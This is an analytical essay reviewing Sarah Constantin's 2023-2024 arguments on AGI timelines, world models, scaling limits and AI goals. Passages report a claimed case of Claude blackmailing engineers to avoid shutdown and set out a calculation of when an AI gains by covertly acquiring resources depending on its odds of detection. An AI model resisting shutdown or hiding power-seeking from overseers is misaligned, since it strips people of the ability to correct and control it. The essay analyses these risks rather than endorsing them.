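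LessWrong readers found this the most impressive part of the essay. One took it to mean that an AI must understand itself well enough to notice when its own concepts are mistaken, which would require new insights about how agents work. The same reader's main counterargument was that AI would have far more money and talent in fifteen years, and that some of it would go to this problem. But that hardly conflicts with an estimate of more than ten years.

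Two other objections are stronger. The first is that people change ontologies without much trouble. They still wanted warm houses after physicists abandoned the caloric theory of heat, because few human goals refer to fundamental physics. The same is true of an AI whose goal is to make a program pass its tests. The requirement matters mainly for an agent that does its own science for a long time and has a goal that depends on the details. The second objection is that an agent can fail the requirement and still be dangerous. After an ontological crisis, it might lose the ability to pursue a goal, as Constantin's argument requires, but it might also settle on a strange translation of its old goal and pursue that competently. MIRI would count that as a failure of alignment.

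### Finding a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical answer to the worry that nobody could detect a world model. It proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model just by watching what the agent chooses.

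An agent is given a machine with a sticky button that works on 70% of presses. The agent succeeds if it turns left and the button then works at most 60 times in 100 presses, or if it turns right and the button then works more than 60 times. A competent agent turns right, because that is much more likely to succeed. If the researchers raise the threshold from 60 one step at a time, the agent will start turning left somewhere around 70, and the switching point shows how reliable the button is. By repeating this for every action in every situation, the researchers can recover the probability of each outcome.

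In the theorem, P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest tasks the agent can handle. The failure rate δ compares it with a perfect agent, so that with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy would. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

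If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. If the agent manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the estimate is still within about 0.22. With tasks of 1,001 sub-goals, that error falls to about 0.07. So even an unreliable agent must know a lot about its environment if it can do very long tasks. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such agents can act perfectly while their choices reveal nothing about those probabilities.

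They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer tasks.

The original theorem covers only agents that never act at random and can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions and shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that flipped a coin between left and right would do at least half as well as the best policy on these either-or choices without revealing any world model.

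These results support Constantin's claim that agency needs a world model. They also make that claim count against her 2023 conclusion, because they treat an AI's success at long, varied tasks as evidence that it has such a model, which a sceptic who accepts the success can't easily deny.

The result is more mixed for causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be perfect at every goal in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous things causes the other, as long as it knows how each of its own actions changes the pair. To cope with a new environment, where someone has cut down the trees or installed a fan, it also needs to know the causal direction. So handling new environments provably takes more causal knowledge than handling new goals, and testing an agent only on new goals could miss the weakness that Constantin was worried about. The theorem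 doesn't help with ontology change, because it assumes a fixed list of states.

How much one expects of a world model also matters. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. A model need only capture what is relevant to its purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) expects more. It cites the theorem to argue that general agents need world models, but says that the settings in which language-model agents work still lack a general-purpose one. It proposes training a language model to predict how such a setting will respond, either as a separate simulator or as part of the agent. So by mid-2026, researchers were arguing about how good and how general these models were.

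### Long tasks and lasting goals

The best test of the essay's conclusion is whether AI systems can now pursue a goal "coherently and persistently". In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents were completing, unaided, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

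A task of that length involves many sub-goals, and an agent that couldn't predict the results of its own commands would rarely finish it. For software, Constantin's doubts about world models and causal reasoning no longer look right, at least in their strong form. The figures are weaker evidence of general competence, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they mostly delegate tasks they expect to work, the 46% figure overstates general competence. The theorem requires competence across a family of goals, and a success rate that varies from 25% to 79% by type of work suggests that the agent's world model is uneven.

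None of this shows that the agents have goals of their own. A researcher sets the task, and the agent stops when it has finished or given up. The agent in the theorem also receives its goal as an input and will work as hard for one goal as for another, so it can know everything about its world without having any lasting preference about it.

In 2025, the blogger behind The Deep Dish accepted that language models had learned causality and world models from text but still denied that they were agents. The blogger argued that a living thing's mistakes put it at risk, because it must keep its temperature and blood sugar within limits or die, while a language model's mistakes have no consequences for it. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the blogger wrote that an agent would need at least a standing reward signal in place of frozen weights, a persistent state in place of brief instances,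 and some way of acting on the world. The coding agents of 2026 plainly have the last of these. The blogger called the whole position "a strong hunch".

One reader, Ali Afroz, replied that it doesn't matter whether an AI has goals of its own if it behaves as though it does. Another noted that a survival instinct is unnecessary, because a system whose only goal is paperclips will work out that it gets more of them if it keeps running. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point with the chess computer Deep Blue, which pursued its objective without human-like feelings.

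The blogger did not dispute the paperclip reasoning but thought that it doesn't apply to language models, because they don't become agents. In response to a report that the AI model Claude had blackmailed engineers who threatened to shut it down, the blogger said that researchers had prompted it to play a part, and that Claude otherwise "happily dies billions of times a day". But this concedes much of the point made by the LessWrong commenter who thought that a model might not act as an agent until prompted. If a prompt is enough to make a model act to protect itself, a careless or malicious user can write that prompt.

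Constantin still held a version of the doubt in 2024, but admitted to not fully understanding it. Constantin suggested that agency might include an awareness of one's own existence, and that an AI might need this awareness before it could robustly protect itself or accumulate resources. Constantin thought no model at the time had it. The claim is hard to test in that form, but researchers could test a more definite part of it by giving one model many unrelated tasks. They would look for an aim that recurs across the tasks, that the model pursues even when this makes its assigned work worse, and that it returns to after being told to stop. Completion rates for four-hour jobs, however high, don't show whether a model has such an aim.

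## Who would build it, and Constantin's 2024 change of mind

The 2023 essay's estimate of more than ten years also depended on a view of how AI researchers behave. If world models, causal reasoning and stable goals all required new ideas, researchers had to want to look for them and funders had to pay for the work. Constantin doubted that either would happen often. Ordinary machine-learning researchers got quick professional rewards for small improvements to existing neural networks, so they had little reason to try anything else. Constantin later described the assumption as being that doing AI differently would be "career suicide" and that nobody would fund it. The dangerous advance would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" prepared to work for years on a distant vision of true AGI.

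Constantin found this hopeful. People like that tend to publish their ideas, so someone could probably find them all and talk to them individually. As long as supporters and opponents of AI stayed on friendly terms, it might be fairly easy to persuade a handful of people not to push their theories too hard. Many might not need persuading, since Constantin assumed that anyone with the insight to build a superintelligence would also see why they shouldn't.

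### How much bigger could the models get?

There was another possible way to reach AGI, which needed no mavericks. Companies could keep making the same models bigger. In *"Scaling Laws" for AI And Some Implications* (April 2023), Constantin tried to work out how far they could go. The post starts from a regularity that researchers had measured in language models:

Loss = A × C^(−a)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, C is the computing power used in training, and A and a are constants. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. A thousand times as much would lower it by about 30%, though nobody could say in advance what the resulting model would be able to do.

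A thousandfold was also about the most growth in computing power that Constantin expected by 2030. GPUs, the chips that train AI, were doubling in speed every 2.31 years, which would make them about eight times faster by then, and the big companies might buy a hundred times as many. For comparison, the computing power behind the largest models had grown 100-million-fold since 2012. This limit depended on world production of GPUs not increasing by much. That was a poor assumption because the buyers were about to become very rich, and production did increase a lot.

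Text was the other limit. The largest training sets had about a trillion words, and the internet held about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, research papers and news. Researchers at Epoch AI expected language models to use it up by 2026 but not to run out of low-quality text until 2034. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of text. If a company gets a thousand times more computing power and splits the increase evenly between N and D, each grows by a factor of √1000, or about 32. The company then needs about 32 trillion words, more than three times the high-quality text on the internet.

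Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, concluded that OpenAI and its competitors would run into the limits of data and hardware within a few years. Constantin was more careful about what would follow. She wrote that steady hardware improvement sets a minimum rate of AI progress but not a maximum, because a better algorithm can do more with the same computing power.

Constantin examined the hardware further in "The Transistor Cliff", an article in *Asterisk*'s issue 03 (2023), which was about AI. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip of a given price doubles about every two years. It had already failed on price, since transistors stopped getting cheaper in 2011. Two physical limits also threatened further shrinking. Manufacturers etch circuits using light, which can't produce details much smaller than its wavelength, and the head of the industry's planning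 body expected that method to reach its limit around 2029. Ordinary heat can also make a transistor switch on or off at random if the transistor is small enough. Constantin expected manufacturers to reach that size with silicon by about 2030.

The article's most pessimistic calculation was about memory. Over twenty years, chips had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic but only 30 times faster at fetching data. A six-month training run already spent about two and a half months moving data. Constantin calculated that if companies would accept at most a doubling of that delay, computing power could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which would put the arrival of GPT-5 in 2040. On the recent trend, computing power would grow 631-fold by 2030.

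This looks too pessimistic even on its own assumptions. Growth of 30 times in twenty years is about 3.3 times in seven years and 18 times in seventeen, so the article's limits leave out the doubled delay that its stated assumptions allow. Including it would raise these to about 7 and 36 times. More seriously, each extra chip comes with its own memory, so a company that buys ten times as many chips gets about ten times as much memory bandwidth. The chips must then spend time exchanging results, but that is a different limit. Constantin presented the memory wall as one scenario among several and listed ways round it, such as stacking chips in layers and rewriting the training software to fetch data less often.

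The article has done fairly well on transistors. *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a LessWrong post that checks earlier claims about Moore's law, reports that the generation of chips introduced in 2023 brought only about a 35% gain in density, which would have taken about ten months at the old pace. According to the post, the data are compatible with both sides of the argument but favour the side that expected trouble.

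AI progress did not slow down when transistor progress did. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, but the name is weak evidence of this, because Constantin used it to mean another step in scale like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which multiplied computing power by roughly 60 to 150. Better algorithms are stronger evidence. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated (with a very wide range), they would be worth a step of that size in two to three years, without any new hardware.

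Constantin had allowed for this at the end of "The Transistor Cliff", writing that AI after scaling might stagnate or accelerate, depending on things less predictable than chip density. One possibility was many different small models, each tuned for a particular job, and in June 2024 Constantin was asking newsletter readers why they hadn't made one yet. So the limits on hardware and text applied to only one route to AGI. The other route, new ideas, still depended on whether anyone would look for them.

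### Would anyone look for the missing ideas?

The LessWrong reader who expected fifteen years of extra money and talent to help with ontology change offered that expectation as a general answer to arguments that some necessary theory is missing. The reader also found the essay's closing idea about persuasion hopeful.

It is hard to believe both. If n groups are able to make the crucial advance, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that they all hold back is 0.95^n, which is 60% for ten groups, 8% for fifty and 0.6% for a hundred. Persuasion might work on a few theorists working alone, but it would almost certainly fail in an industry with a hundred funded teams. Real groups influence each other, so a shared taboo would improve the odds, and a visible success by one team would make them much worse.

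Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for holding back. In the same issue of Asterisk, Carl Robichaud notes that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Only nine have the bomb today. Many others could have built one, but in Robichaud's account nearly all of them weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. These were governments, though, and from 1968 they had a treaty with inspections. A better AI model, unlike a bomb, can also start making money for its owner straight away.

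The persuasion plan also matters to the objection that a distant AGI is still frightening if alignment is very hard. If the only people able to build AGI can be talked out of it, the delay never has to end, and even someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible can be fairly calm. Without the plan, AGI is only delayed, and the commenter who would have remained a "doomer" was right. Constantin soon gave up the assumption behind the plan.

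### "Rethinking AI"

Constantin published "Rethinking AI" on 24 May 2024, thirteen months after the essay it revised. Constantin no longer stood by that essay as written, and now thought "the way to bet" was that the industry would sooner or later create minds as fully intelligent as ours. Constantin gave no date for this and was still not worried "on an emotional level".

One reason for the change was investment in robots, which matter to the argument because a machine that acts on the world can learn about causes from the results. In 2023, Constantin had expected nobody to invest seriously in AI-trained robots. Training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and a robot carrying its own AI chips couldn't compete on price with one that followed fixed instructions. Even ordinary industrial robots were rare outside car and electronics factories, and chatbots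 were an easier way to make money. Then Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Skild reportedly raised close to $300 million for a general model to control robots. Constantin admitted to feeling "a little silly". The funding refuted the prediction that nobody would invest, but it didn't make simulations more realistic or robots cheaper.

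Constantin had also believed in a sharp division between working engineers and people who dreamed about AGI, as there had seemed to be in the 2010s. But by 2024, Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), had co-founded a company to build AGI. Constantin had also met people who seemed both insightful and in favour of building it, which contradicted the assumption that insight would make people refuse.

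Constantin traced these mistakes to a general one about people and markets. Constantin's earlier view was that most people are cliquish, blinkered and lazy, and that many valuable things never get done. The old examples were nuclear power, gene therapy and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). This view overlooked selection. When whoever builds the most powerful technology stands to gain a huge sum, the timidity of the average researcher hardly matters, because the money goes to the exceptions and only one group in a hundred has to succeed.

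One of Constantin's examples was Tesla, which had bet on driving with cameras alone while others added lidar, a laser sensor. Constantin thought Tesla's lead in autonomy partly vindicated the bet, but admitted being out of touch with the industry. Tesla was a poor example of success, since Waymo's driverless taxis, which use lidar, were already carrying paying passengers. It is still a good example of a company funding the harder approach, and the argument about selection requires only that.

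Constantin argued that difficulty, expense and weirdness can't permanently block something lucrative enough, "absent prohibition by force". That exception explains some of the old counterexamples, because governments restricted nuclear power and gene therapy. It doesn't explain nanotechnology, which no law forbids. Perhaps the difference is that nobody could sell a partly developed nanotechnology, whereas language models earned money long before anyone thought they were minds, so developers could profit from each step.

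The exception also fits poorly with Constantin's politics, which in the post still mostly favour AI developers over activists who want regulation. If force can stop a lucrative technology and persuasion can't, anyone who thinks superintelligence is a terrible idea has a better reason to want regulation than they had in 2023.

Constantin thus conceded most of what the LessWrong reader had said about investment. The reader had given it fifteen years, and Constantin accepted the main point after little more than one. The evidence showed only that people would fund attempts, which could still fail. Constantin now expected the attempts to succeed eventually, which is a reasonable bet if nothing about the missing ideas is impossible, but funding rounds alone don't show that they will.

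### The doubts that remained

Constantin still thought that mastering the physical world takes interaction with it. A language model trained only on public or purchased data would not invent molecular nanotechnology, because papers, manuals and diagrams don't contain enough of the information needed to make a device work. Constantin had some experience of experimental work. According to a profile on Newsletterly's *Sarah Constantin* page, Constantin founded a longevity research nonprofit, which found that ground-up pineal glands don't make mice live longer.

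The best-known AI successes of 2025 and 2026 hardly test this doubt, because they came in contest mathematics and software, where a computer can check much of the work without a laboratory. A reader of "Rethinking AI" pointed to the X-62A Vista, a modified F-16 that an AI flew in mock dogfights against human pilots, with a person aboard who could switch the AI off. The flights showed impressive control of an existing machine, but Constantin's claim was about inventing new ones.

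If the claim is true, how much safety does it buy? Mowshowitz found it absurd that robotics could hold back an AI smarter than people, since it could get people to build what it needed at the start. It could get them to run experiments too, but it couldn't make cells grow faster. Suppose that a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and that an AI does everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

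1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

With w = 0.7 and s = 100, the factor is only about 1.4. But if the AI also chooses its experiments so well that it needs a tenth as many, the factor is about 14. So a lot depends on how many experiments a better mind can skip. Constantin's claim that inventions won't work on the first try implies that it will need some experiments, but it could still need far fewer than people do.

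The prediction about drugs is more definite. Constantin was willing to bet that no version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would replace laboratory experiments. Every drug that entered clinical trials would still have been tested in vitro (on cells or molecules outside a living body) before any tests on animals. A single counterexample would refute this, but Constantin can never quite win the bet because it has no end date.

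It is also a very safe bet. In vitro tests are cheap compared with animal studies, and regulators generally want some of them, such as a check on whether a new drug causes mutations in bacteria, before people take it. Companies would therefore have reason to run them even if AI had made them scientifically pointless. A harder test of Constantin's view would be to count how many compounds a company has to make before it finds one that works. If AI cut that number from thousands to ten, the bet would still hold, but Constantin would have lost much of the reason for making it.

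The last remaining doubt, about agency, concerned the models of May 2024, so evidence from later models can't refute it. It didn't reassure one reader, who can hold simple conversations when half asleep but can't do any maths and remembers nothing afterwards. They thought language models were like this half-awake part of the mind, but with superhuman abilities. They also thought that, since AI already had superhuman vision and language, a breakthrough in agency would leave less than five years before superhuman AGI. The comparison no longer fits in one respect, because language models have become good at maths and programming, which the reader can't do when half asleep. But this strengthens the reader's worry, since fewer of the abilities needed for AGI are missing.

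### What would an AGI want?

Once Constantin expected AGI, Constantin had to address the third premise of the argument for doom, that AGI's goals would conflict with ours. Constantin admitted to having given it little serious thought, and until recently had half agreed with a commenter who called such speculation theological. Constantin now thought that if anyone could know in advance whether AGI meant doom, they would have to use a priori reasoning, which is usually less reliable than reasoning from plenty of evidence. This seems slightly too strong, because experiments on weaker models can provide some evidence, though nobody knows how well it applies to stronger ones.

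Constantin wanted to know how likely it is that a nonhuman mind would have goals incompatible with human life, or with any successor that we would be glad to have. Being human isn't the test, since a modern Western reader may find a Star Trek android more sympathetic than Genghis Khan. The usual argument for pessimism is instrumental convergence, but an AI's reason to seek power also depends on its chance of getting away with it. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of reaching its goal with what it has, and a 90% chance if it secretly acquires more resources, but that people catch it and shut it down with probability c. Seeking power helps only if

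0.9 × (1 − c) > 0.6

which means that c must be below one third. A weak AI that people easily catch does better by behaving itself. The same AI with the same goal does better by seeking power once it is good enough at avoiding detection, so its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence about what it will do later. The calculation leaves out any other values that might stop the AI.

Constantin also asked about "wrapper-minds", AIs whose whole intelligence serves one rigid goal. Perhaps a goal rigid enough to be incompatible with our survival would also make the AI ineffectual in the real world. The caloric-maximizing agent gives this some support, since it was stuck when physical theory changed. But an AI with a rigid goal can still be very flexible about how it pursues that goal.

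Constantin also asked whether selection by trainers and customers could make AI friendly by default, comparing it to the natural selection that shaped human brains. Market selection had convinced Constantin that somebody would build AGI, and it also favours models that people find pleasant and reliable. Buyers can abandon a model that lies to them or deletes their files, but they can't select against a goal that has never affected what the model does. How much this matters depends on whether such a goal could arise in training and stay hidden through years of use, which Constantin left open.
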